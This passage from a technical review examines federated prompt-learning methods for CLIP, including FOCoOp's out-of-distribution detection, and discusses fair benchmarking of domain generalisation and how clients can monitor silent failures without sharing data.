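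FedDSPG's results on DomainNet are hard to interpret. For quick drawings, the comparison lists 12.1% for CoOp, 56.1% for FedCLIP and 60.4% for PromptFL. Tan and colleagues measured 15.7% for unmodified CLIP on these drawings, and FedCLIP changes CLIP so little that it is unlikely to have added 40 points. Wu and colleagues took some baseline results from other papers and reran others, so the figures may come from tests with different numbers of classes.

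None of the three comparisons includes untouched CLIP, so the most important margin, the gain over that model, has to be estimated. In tests by Singha and colleagues, FedCLIP scored within a point of untouched CLIP on unseen domains. If that also holds here, FedDSPG gains about 6 points over untouched CLIP on Office-Home and 2.5 on PACS.

The closest comparison for FaST-PT is Kong and colleagues' result for CLIP without further training, 94.4% on PACS and 80.6% on VLCS. FaST-PT's margins over that result would be about 4 and 5 points, but a larger CLIP model would probably do better without training, which would reduce the margins. There is no good comparison for FedDCG.

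A gain over PromptFL is not enough to justify any of these methods. Singha and colleagues found PromptFL 3.6 points below unmodified CLIP on unseen domains, so a method that beats PromptFL by 3 or 4 points may only undo the harm done by PromptFL's training. If the new domain has a name, a team should also try unmodified CLIP with a prompt that includes it, such as "a sketch of a {label}", which requires no training.

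GPR-NIAM suits federations that can communicate only once. FedDEAP uses two prompts, one shared and one for the client's domain, so it is an alternative to FaST-PT when clients have clearly different styles.

FaST-PT, FedDSPG and FedDCG all assume that clients know which domain their images belong to, but a hospital whose archive covers several scanners may not. *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026) addresses this with a short discovery phase that finds "pseudo-domains" in the clients' data. The classifier then has one output for each pair of pseudo-domain and class, for example 35 outputs for five pseudo-domains and seven classes.

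### Estimating whether an input belongs to the task

The methods above always choose one of the class names, so they would label the tractor as an animal. FOCoOp, from Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FOCoOp*, adds prompts that describe what does not belong to the task. Each client has three sets:

- **Shared prompts**, one per class, which the server combines across clients.
- **Local prompts**, also one per class, which never leave the client. The model uses a mixture of the shared and the local prompt for each class.
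- **Out-of-distribution prompts**, 100 in the experiments, which should match none of the client's images. They start from words in the dictionary database WordNet whose meanings are far from the task's classes.

Let $S(x, t) = \exp(\text{sim}(x, t)/\tau)$ measure how well image $x$ matches prompt $t$. The probability that the image belongs to the task is

$$P(\text{task} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_c S(x, t_c)}{\sum_c S(x, t_c) + \sum_u S(x, t_u^o)},$$

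where $t_c$ are the class prompts and $t_u^o$ the out-of-distribution prompts. The next table uses three classes, two out-of-distribution prompts that started as "engine" and "violin", and a temperature of 0.01. The similarities are invented.

| Image | Cow | Horse | Camel | Engine | Violin | P(task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cow | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | over 99.9% |
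| Photograph of a tractor | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Sketch of a cow | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 74% |
| Photograph of a deer | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 99.8% |

For the tractor, the three class terms are $e^{19}$, $e^{18}$ and $e^{17}$, and the other two are $e^{22}$ and $e^{17}$. The class terms make up only 7% of the total, so the model can reject the image. A softmax over the three animals alone would have given "cow" a probability of 67%.

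Clients train all three sets of prompts to raise both the probability of the correct class and $P(\text{task} \mid x)$ on their own images. They have no foreign images, so they train the out-of-distribution prompts only not to match the images they hold.

Training on a few local images could leave the boundary in the wrong place, so the client looks for the worst case before each update. It adds small random changes to the shared and out-of-distribution prompts, then adjusts those changes over several steps to maximise the loss. A penalty keeps the altered prompts close to the originals. The client then trains the model to give the right answer even with the altered prompts. The hope is that a model that tolerates poorly fitting prompts will also tolerate poorly fitting images.

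For the detection results, Liao and colleagues used maximum concept matching, an established score based on the similarity between image and text vectors, rather than $P(\text{task} \mid x)$. The formula thus explains what training encourages, but it is not the exact rule used to compute the published FPR95.

### Stopping one client from rejecting what another knows

Suppose a zoo has images only of camels and a farm has images only of cows. If one of the zoo's out-of-distribution prompts drifts towards cows, nothing in the zoo's data corrects it. The zoo's model may then reject a cow that the farm's model would recognise. If the server simply collected all such prompts, it would spread the error.

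FOCoOp's server therefore compares the out-of-distribution prompts with the classes of the whole federation:

1. It averages the shared prompts for each class, weighting clients by their number of images of that class. In this example, only the farm influences the prompt for "cow".
2. It pools the out-of-distribution prompts. Ten clients with 100 each give 1,000.
3. It matches these with the shared class prompts by optimal transport. Each class has the same amount to distribute, and sending it to a distant prompt costs more. Out-of-distribution prompts close to a class therefore receive a lot, and distant ones receive little.
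4. It treats the prompts that receive the most as descriptions of known classes, and moves the shared class prompts part of the way towards them.
5. It sends the 100 prompts that receive the least back to all clients as the new out-of-distribution prompts.

The cow-like prompt from the zoo should end up in step 4, where it helps describe cows instead of excluding them. The server needs only prompts and class counts for this, not images, but the counts reveal which classes each client holds.

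With 100 classes, 100 out-of-distribution prompts and 16 vectors per prompt, a client using the method uploads about 1.6 million numbers (6.6 megabytes) per round. That is 200 times the size of PromptFL's single prompt, but a hospital could still upload it easily.

### FOCoOp's results

Liao and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among ten clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which gives strong label skew. They changed the brightness of images to create covariate shift, and used photographs of textures as foreign images. FedGalLoP is a federated version of a method that learns several prompts from whole images and parts of images.

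| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with changed brightness | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 71.2% | 67.6% | 76.6% |
| FedOTP | 76.8% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptFolio | 80.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |
| FedGalLoP | 80.5% | 77.6% | 60.7% |
| FOCoOp | 82.4% | 78.5% | 46.6% |
| FOCoOp without the server's matching | 78.7% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| FOCoOp without the separation training on clients | 79.2% | 76.0% | 54.3% |

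FOCoOp improved detection far more than accuracy, with an FPR95 14 points lower than FedGalLoP's and an accuracy only 2 points higher. The server's matching and the training on clients contributed about equally. The detector still accepted almost half of the texture images, which is too many for most uses.

FOCoOp detected foreign images much better when the ten clients had no classes in common. Its FPR95 was between 16% and 24% on four foreign datasets, compared with 34% to 52% for FedGalLoP. Each client had only ten classes to recognise in that test, which probably made foreign images easier to separate. With a nearly even split, FOCoOp's FPR95 was 51.0%. Results are likely to be closer to this when all clients handle the same long list of classes.

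Changed brightness is also a mild shift. In the test without common classes, FOCoOp scored 91.8% on images with changed brightness, but only 60.8% on images blurred as if seen through frosted glass and 60.3% on images with random noise. Its average score over 19 such changes was 79.6%, compared with 77.1% for FedGalLoP.

On five smaller datasets, some of FOCoOp's leads are very large because baselines performed very poorly. PromptFL, for example, scored 11.9% on food photographs. FedGalLoP is a more useful comparison, and it beat FOCoOp on pet photographs, with an FPR95 of 1.7% against 5.5%.

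FOCoOp was only slightly more accurate than the other methods on new artistic styles. When one domain was left out at a time, it averaged 87.7% on ten classes of DomainNet, against 87.3% for FedGalLoP and 86.7% for PromptFL. On Office-Caltech10, a set of office objects from four sources, FOCoOp averaged 98.2%, FedGalLoP 98.0% and PromptFL 96.8%.

These comparisons also leave out untuned CLIP. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 64.9%, so FOCoOp probably improves accuracy substantially on that dataset. There is no such figure to compare with FOCoOp's FPR95, but a team can easily measure one with maximum concept matching, which needs only class texts and no training.

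### Why the two tasks conflict

A detector can fail to distinguish a known object in a new style from an unknown object, because both fit the class texts less well than ordinary images do. In the worked example, the sketch of the cow has a $P(\text{task} \mid x)$ of 74% and the deer has 99.8%, so any threshold that accepts the sketch also accepts the deer.

Training can make a model more or less likely to accept unfamiliar images. Training on imitated styles helps it recognise a cow in an image unlike its training photographs, but may also lead it to accept a deer as a cow. Training with out-of-distribution prompts makes it more likely to reject poor matches, which may include sketches of known objects.

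Some published results fit this pattern. Under moderate label skew on CIFAR-100, FedOTP wrongly accepted 74% of foreign images and PromptFL accepted 82%, but FedOTP's accuracy was 7 points lower. FOCoOp did better than both on accuracy and on detection, so the two goals do not always conflict. Better representations can help with both tasks, but after training, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

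The usual measures can hide the conflict. FPR95 does not measure how many known objects in a new style the threshold rejects, and accuracy under shift normally counts every image, including those the detector would reject. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 sketches correctly when it has to label them all. If its detector rejects 300 sketches, 200 of which the model would have classified correctly, users receive correct answers for only 65% of the sketches, although the published accuracy would be 85%.

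A fair test therefore needs four groups of images: known and unknown objects, each in known and new styles. The team sets one rejection threshold using the known objects in known styles, then reports the rejection rate for all four groups and the share of known objects that the model both accepts and labels correctly. The unknown objects should include some similar to the known classes, such as deer for a classifier of cows and horses, because textures and landscapes alone are too easy.

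The papers on FaST-PT, FedDSPG and FedDCG don't report FPR95, so readers can't tell whether better accuracy on new styles came with more false acceptances. A client could also combine the two approaches by running FaST-PT's imitated sketch vectors through its detector to estimate how many real sketches the detector would reject, then relaxing the threshold for images that look like sketches. Because the imitated vectors are approximations, this would give only a first estimate.

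### Signs of failure

A team can look for the following signs before release. Most of them require only counts or averages from the clients.

| Sign | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the held-out domain is below that of untouched CLIP | The prompts fit the clients' styles too closely | Use untouched CLIP, or train for fewer rounds |
| Domain weights are nearly the same for every test image | The model is not adapting to the style | Compare with equal weights, and drop the weighting if nothing changes |
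| One domain gets almost all the weight, but accuracy is low | The image resembles no training domain, and the weights must still add up to 1 | Treat the image as a new domain and collect a few labelled examples |
| Accuracy on new styles and FPR95 both rise after training | The model has become too tolerant | Raise the threshold, or add out-of-distribution prompts for the objects it accepts |
| Most accepted foreign images receive the same one or two labels | Those class texts match too broadly | Reword the class texts and test near relatives of these classes |
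| The model rejects far more known objects in one style than in others | The detector treats an unusual style as a foreign object | Set the threshold separately for that style |
| One client rejects many more genuine images than the rest | The threshold does not suit its camera or its class mix | Set the threshold on that client's own images |
| An out-of-distribution prompt lies close to another client's class | The client has learned to reject what others know | Repeat the server's matching and remove the prompt |

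## Comparing methods fairly and monitoring the model in use

A gain of two or three points over a baseline may come from a better method, more tuning, a lucky run or a weak baseline. The cause is especially hard to determine for federated vision-language methods, because several of the papers proposing them omit unmodified CLIP as a baseline or use baselines that perform suspiciously badly. Even a real gain applies only to data like the test data. Once the model is in use, the images may change, and the server in a federation cannot look at them.

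### How plain training caught up with specialised methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine ways of training a classifier on several domains. One was plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the domains and minimises the average loss. The other eight are designed to do better on new domains, for example by making the features of different domains look alike. For every test domain, they tried each method with 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all.

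No method beat plain training's average over the seven datasets by more than one point. Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to their larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They accept that the same changes might also improve some of the older methods.

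Their results also show how much unfair tuning can distort a comparison. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM is one point worse than plain training in the first row and 0.3 points better in the second. Comparing IRM tuned on the test domain with the baseline from the first row would show a gain of 2.2 points. Nearly all of IRM's improvement between the rows comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2%.

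### Rules for believing a reported gain

Every method, including the baseline, should get the same number of settings to try. Suppose that the settings make no difference and that test accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 runs will then score about 1.9 points more than a single run on average, so a team that reports its best run for the new method and one run for the baseline will tend to show a gain even if the new method is no better. Equal budgets put complicated methods at a disadvantage, because 20 tries cover less of their possible settings. That seems right, since a hospital that adopts such a method will face the same problem.

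The choice among these settings must not involve data from the test domain. In a federation, this is easiest with three separate sets of clients for training, choosing the settings and the final test. Held-back images from the training clients are a weaker guide, because a shortcut that helps in training also helps on them. In pooled training, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributed this to shortcuts in the validation data.

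Each method needs more than one run. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two methods' averages has a margin of error of about 2.3 points with three runs each, and about 0.9 with ten. In federated experiments, each run should also use a new division of the data among the clients, because an unlucky division can hurt one method more than another. Retesting a released model, as Prasad and Pant did for FedTPG, does not measure any of this variation.

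The comparison should include the untouched model and report results for each domain separately. When Wang and colleagues combined label skew with domain shift, training language and vision prompts together raised CLIP's average accuracy on DomainNet from 73.7% to 80.9%. About 60% of that gain came from quick drawings, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 54.0%. The other five domains gained 3.5 points on average. An organisation that never handles quick drawings should expect a gain closer to 3.5 points than to 7, and perhaps less, since the clients in this test held data from all six domains.

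The other necessary baseline is plain averaging of the same trainable parts. If a new method trains adapters, it should be compared with federated averaging of those adapters, using the same encoder and number of rounds. Otherwise, the gain may come from the adapters rather than the new way of combining them.

Finally, it helps to know how much there was to gain. An upper bound comes from training the same network on labelled data from the target domain itself. We can then calculate the share of the gap that a method closes:

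$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{plain}}}{A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{plain}}}$$

$A_{\text{plain}}$ is the accuracy of plain training, and $A_{\text{target}}$ is the accuracy of the network trained on the target. A 2-point gain closes half of a 4-point gap but only a tenth of a 20-point gap. The share of the gap closed is meaningless when the gap is tiny, because chance alone can move it from 0% to 100%.

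### MMDG-Bench

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied most of these rules to models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers plain training and eight specialised methods on 95 tasks, for which they trained 7,402 networks. The tasks come from six datasets:

- EPIC-Kitchens and HAC test the recognition of actions in video. EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions, filmed by the person doing them in three kitchens. HAC has seven, performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
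- HUST Motor tests the diagnosis of motor faults from vibration and sound under four operating conditions.
- Three further datasets test whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, from video, audio and text.

None of the trained networks is a CLIP-style model. The team tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose between them using validation data from the training domains. They then ran the chosen settings with two more random seeds and averaged the results.

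The next table gives average accuracy on unseen domains for plain training, two of the specialised methods and the upper bound. MBCD keeps one kind of input from dominating the others during training, partly by leaving inputs out at random. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from those of another.

| Dataset | Plain training | MBCD | MOOSA | Upper bound | Gap closed by MBCD | Gap closed by MOOSA |
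|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78% | 64.87% | 63.76% | 71.05% | 45% | 35% |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.93% | 70.17% | 70.95% | 92.81% | 5% | 8% |
| Motor faults | 69.90% | 69.14% | 78.23% | 99.87% | −3% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 62.34% | 66.60% | 75.22% | −34% | 10% |

On EPIC-Kitchens, MBCD was the best method, gaining 5.09 of the 11.27 points (45%) between plain training and the upper bound. On motor faults it came last, below plain training. A team that chose MBCD for motors because of its kitchen results would have done extra work and ended up with a slightly worse model.

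According to the paper's abstract, the specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over plain training. That fits the results on sentiment, where the best method gained less than a point, and arguably on HAC, where it gained two, but not a 5-point gain on EPIC-Kitchens or an 8-point gain on motor faults, which the paper later calls significant.

"Modest and hard to predict" would be a better description of the results than "marginal". MOOSA and two other methods, CMRF and JAT, beat plain training in average accuracy in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs, by between 0.4 and 8.3 points. Luck is unlikely to explain all of this, although eight of the ten combinations use the same two video datasets and so are not independent. There is still a case for the cautious wording. We learn which of the eight methods is best only after seeing the test results, and the best of eight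 equally good methods will lead by a point or more through luck. The main results also don't include any measure of how much the runs differed.

Dong and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the two video datasets without any training on the task, and these results are probably the most useful ones for anyone working with CLIP. On HAC, the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP scored 91.1%, which is 20 points more than the best specialised method and close to the upper bound. On human actions it scored 93.8%, above the upper bound of 92.8%. This is possible because the "upper bound" is only the best result that one particular network achieved with one particular amount of target data.

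On EPIC-Kitchens, by contrast, plain training scored 59.8%, while the best untouched model, the smaller of two versions of the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL, scored 39.7%. Web images give good coverage of the styles and common actions needed to tell "cartoon character running" from "cartoon character drinking", but they seem to contain far fewer examples of fine differences between what two hands do in a kitchen. On HAC, the methods differed by 2 points while a model that needed no training scored 20 points higher, which only a comparison that includes the untouched model can show.

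### The federated counterpart

*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) does for federated training roughly what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did for pooled data. It compares 14 methods on seven datasets, usually with 100 clients. The image models were ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers, so the same design can be used to test CLIP, though the scores do not apply to it.

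Its most useful part is a way to control how much the clients' domains differ. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ images and there are $C$ clients, client $c$ receives

$$n_{d,c} = \lambda\,\frac{n_d}{C} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{n_d}{C_d}$$

images of it if $d$ is one of the client's own domains, and only the first term otherwise. $C_d$ is the number of clients to which the domain belongs. Take 1,000 photographs, 1,000 sketches and four clients, two for each style. At $\lambda = 1$, all four clients hold 250 photographs and 250 sketches. At $\lambda = 0$, the first two hold 500 photographs each and no sketches. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they hold 475 photographs and 25 sketches each. The rule uses every image exactly once, which Dirichlet sampling does not guarantee when it divides domains.

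Bai and colleagues also propose two ratios for judging a dataset before comparing methods on it. The first divides the accuracy of plain pooled training on the test domain by its accuracy when the training data include images from that domain. The second divides the accuracy of federated averaging by that of pooled training, both on familiar domains. For the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, the first ratio is 0.45, and the second falls from 0.87 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.57 at $\lambda = 0$, so new camera locations and federated training are both serious problems. For PACS, with the domains the team used, the ratios are 0.96 and 1.00, which leaves hardly any room for a better method to improve on these baselines.

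The next table gives the results for plain averaging and the best other method at $\lambda = 0$. Scores are percentages, and those for iWildCam are macro F1.

| Dataset | Pooled plain training | Averaging, λ = 1 | Averaging, λ = 0.1 | Averaging, λ = 0 | Best other method, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, several hospitals) | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
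| iWildCam | 34 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 77 | 61 | 52 | 45 | 83 |
| CivilComments (malicious comments) | 54 | 36 | 35 | 33 | 44 |

In the first three rows, the test domain is new, and plain averaging does at least as well as every other method at λ = 0. These results support Bai and colleagues' recommendation to include plain averaging in every comparison.

In the last two rows, by contrast, all the groups occur in training, but some are small or a shortcut fails on them, and the test measures how well the model does on those groups. Plain averaging did badly here. The best method in both rows was AFL, which gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss. The paper's commentary mentions only FedDG as beating plain averaging on CelebA, but in its results FedDG is about level with plain averaging, while AFL and several others are far ahead. AFL is not a general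 solution, since it scored only 3 on iWildCam at $\lambda = 0$.

Methods such as IRM work by comparing domains, so they reduce to plain training when each client has data from only one domain.

The number of clients also affects the comparison. On PACS, with a fixed number of rounds, many of the specialised methods lost a lot of accuracy beyond 10 clients, and two of those designed for federated use failed beyond 20, while the accuracy of plain averaging barely changed. Many of the prompt-learning results for CLIP come from tests with five or ten clients, so anyone running a larger federation should repeat the comparison at that size. With total computation held constant, accuracy on the new domain in PACS peaked at about 10 communication rounds, so the number of rounds should also be tuned for every method.

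The two benchmarks seem to disagree on the choice of validation data. Bai and colleagues usually got better models by validating on a separate domain, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results with held-back images from the training domains (67.0% against 63.8% with plain training). Without the coloured digits, that gap shrinks to 0.8 points. Leaving out a domain also removes a third of the training domains when there are only three, but less than 1% when there are 243, as in iWildCam. Bai and colleagues advise against it for two or three training domains.

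Vision-language research has produced parts of such a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues vary the model, the fine-tuning strategy and the federated algorithm, but not the domain at test time. Singha and colleagues leave out domains and include untouched CLIP when testing their own method. For FedMPT, Wang and colleagues trained clients on 48 object classes of COCO and tested the shared model on 17 others, where every method lost a great deal of accuracy. The standard domain generalisation datasets may also be too small for models like CLIP. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) raises this problem and adds a larger dataset drawn from ImageNet. To run its own fair test, a team can divide such a dataset among 50 or 100 clients with the $\lambda$ rule, then compare untouched CLIP, averaged prompts and the new method with equal tuning.

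### Failures that the server cannot see

A model that won a fair comparison can still fail at one client after release. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that the privacy rules of federated learning make such failures hard to notice. The server has no client images, so it usually has no test data that resemble a particular client's. When secure aggregation is used, the updates are encrypted so that the server sees only their sum. A failure at a few clients also hardly affects the overall average. Suppose that 100 clients of equal size all start at 80% accuracy, and that an update raises 97 of them to 82% and lowers three to 40%. The server would record a rise in average accuracy to 80.7%.

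Oh and Bui define several measures that would reveal these failures. Let $M(F, s)$ be the performance of model $F$ on a part $s$ of the data. For two groups of people $g_a$ and $g_b$, the bias is

$$\text{Bias}(F) = \left|M(F, g_a) - M(F, g_b)\right|,$$

and federated training has amplified it if the shared model's bias is larger than the pretrained model's. This needs some care. If a model used to detect a disease in 80% of men and 75% of women who have it, and now detects it in 90% and 78%, the bias has grown from 5 points to 12 although both groups are better off. The two accuracies should therefore stand next to the difference.

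The disparity across clients is the standard deviation of the model's performance on their data $P_1$ to $P_K$:

$$\text{Disp}(F) = \text{std}\left(M(F, P_1), \ldots, M(F, P_K)\right)$$

In the example with 100 clients, it jumps from 0 to 7.2 points while the average hardly moves.

The third measure concerns clients that keep a personalised model. If $F_k$ is client $k$'s model, we compare $M(F_k, P_j)$, its performance on client $j$'s data, with $M(F_k, P_k)$, its performance on client $k$'s own data. The table below gives an invented example with three hospitals, and its last two rows add the untouched model and the shared one.

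| Model | Data of hospital A | Data of hospital B | Data of hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 92% | 74% | 51% |
| B's model | 76% | 90% | 55% |
| C's model | 60% | 62% | 94% |
| Untouched model | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| Shared model | 86% | 85% | 66% |

The three personalised models average 92% on their own hospitals' data and 63% on other hospitals' data. If each hospital tested only its own model on its own data, as many papers on personalisation do, none of the three hospitals would see this 29-point loss.

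The columns help to explain the loss. The untouched model gets 75% of C's images right, so the images are not difficult in themselves. A's and B's models score 24 and 20 points lower on them, so training at A and B has damaged something the model needs for C's images. The two models lose little on each other's data, where A's model is 3 points below the untouched model and B's is level with it.

The shared model's average is 79%, 3 points above the untouched model's, but its disparity is 9.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the untouched model. Hospital C has lost 9 points by joining. It would be better off with its own model for its present scanner, or with the untouched model if its images are likely to change. Hospitals A and B could keep training together.

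Differences in class mix can produce a similar table, and may have done so with the EuroSAT satellite images. Averaging accuracy over classes, so that each diagnosis counts equally, corrects for this.

### How strong the case for silent failures is

Oh and Bui describe six kinds of failure and how one might lead to another. The six are bias, disparity, loss on other clients' data, misplaced confidence, and two forms of damage to a model's general abilities and safety training. They ran no experiments, so they don't estimate how often these failures occur. They do cite experiments, including Chang and Shokri's, in which federated training increased bias on one task but not on two others. These results are enough reason to check a federation for bias, but not to assume it is present.

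Oh and Bui also rated 12 benchmarks by which failures each one measures. The six federated benchmarks focus on issues such as speed and uneven data, and by these ratings none of them directly measures performance outside a client's own domain. The six centralised ones measure behaviour but require direct access to the model. Oh and Bui admit that the ratings are partly subjective. The findings also depend on which benchmarks they chose. The benchmark of Bai and colleagues, which is not among the 12, directly tests federated models on new domains, but it uses public data and simulated clients, so it does not help monitor a real federation.

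The argument about privacy is correct for the server but easy to overstate, because the clients have the images, often the labels, and a copy of the shared model. Nothing in federated learning prevents them from testing that copy and reporting a few numbers. Failures go undetected mainly when nobody has asked the clients to run such tests.

### What clients can check without moving data

| Question | What each client computes on its own data | What leaves the client |
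|---|---|---|
| Is the shared model worse than the untouched one anywhere? | Accuracy of both models | A 1 if it is clearly worse, otherwise a 0 |
| How unequal are the clients? | Accuracy of the shared model | The accuracy and its square |
| Does the model treat groups differently? | Accuracy for each group | The size of the difference |
| Does confidence match accuracy? | Calibration error | The error |
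| Do personalised models work elsewhere? | Accuracy of other clients' models | The accuracies, but the models have to travel |

Most of these checks work even under secure aggregation, because the server needs only sums. For the disparity, it adds up the clients' accuracies $a_k$ and their squares and calculates

$$\text{Disp}^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k^2 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k\right)^2.$$

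For the shared model in the hospital example, the variance is 6,325.7 − 6,241 = 84.7, so the standard deviation is 9.2. This shows that results differ a lot between hospitals without revealing to the server which one is doing badly, although Hospital C already knows that it is. With only three clients, a sum hides very little. A difference between groups can also expose individuals if a group has only a handful of patients, so clients should leave out groups below a minimum size.

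A measure can change depending on whether the clients calculate it before or after the server combines their numbers. Calibration error, for example, is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident in all its answers, and is right 65% of the time at one client and 95% at another of the same size. Over both clients together it is right 80% of the time, so the calibration error is zero. If each client calculates its own error first, both report 15 percentage points. Opposite biases can cancel in the same way, as in the earlier example of two hospitals.

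Filling in the table of personalised models is harder. Each model has to be tested on every client's data, so three clients need nine tests and 50 need 2,500. Sharing the models takes little bandwidth if they differ only in a 33-kilobyte prompt, since 50 prompts take up less than 2 megabytes. But methods such as PromptFolio and BLEND keep the local part of the model on the client, and a part trained on a few patients could reveal something about them. A federation that wants to keep the local parts private can instead have each client test its personalised model on a public dataset that contains the other clients' classes. This test is cruder, since public images may look nothing like those of hospital C.

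Labels become scarce after release, and results from Dong and colleagues suggest that a team should not rely on the model's confidence to detect errors. On HAC, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 67% to 77% of the wrong ones, depending on the method. CMRF was one of the more accurate methods, yet its confidence was the least reliable for identifying mistakes. These were video and audio models, so a team should measure the same figure for its own model before deciding how much to trust its confidence.

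Clients can still watch for changes in the input without labels. They can track the share of images that the model rejects, the mix of predicted classes and the average image vector, and compare these with their values at release. A sudden change may only reflect winter or a new hospital ward, so it is a reason to label some images, not proof of failure. Faulty inputs deserve a separate check, and blank or blurred images are easy to count. In the HAC tests, a blurred picture lowered the score by 8 to 13 points and a missing one by 37 to 44, whereas missing audio lowered it by about 3 at most.

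A small labelled sample is the most dependable check. If 20 hospitals each label 50 new images a month and the true accuracy is 80%, the pooled sample estimates overall accuracy to within about 2.5 points. Each hospital's own sample estimates its accuracy only to within about 11 points, so it needs several months of labels to detect anything smaller than a large drop. Each hospital should also run the original model on the same images. If the shared model remains clearly less accurate, the hospital can remove the prompt or adapter, which restores the original model because the pretrained weights never changed.
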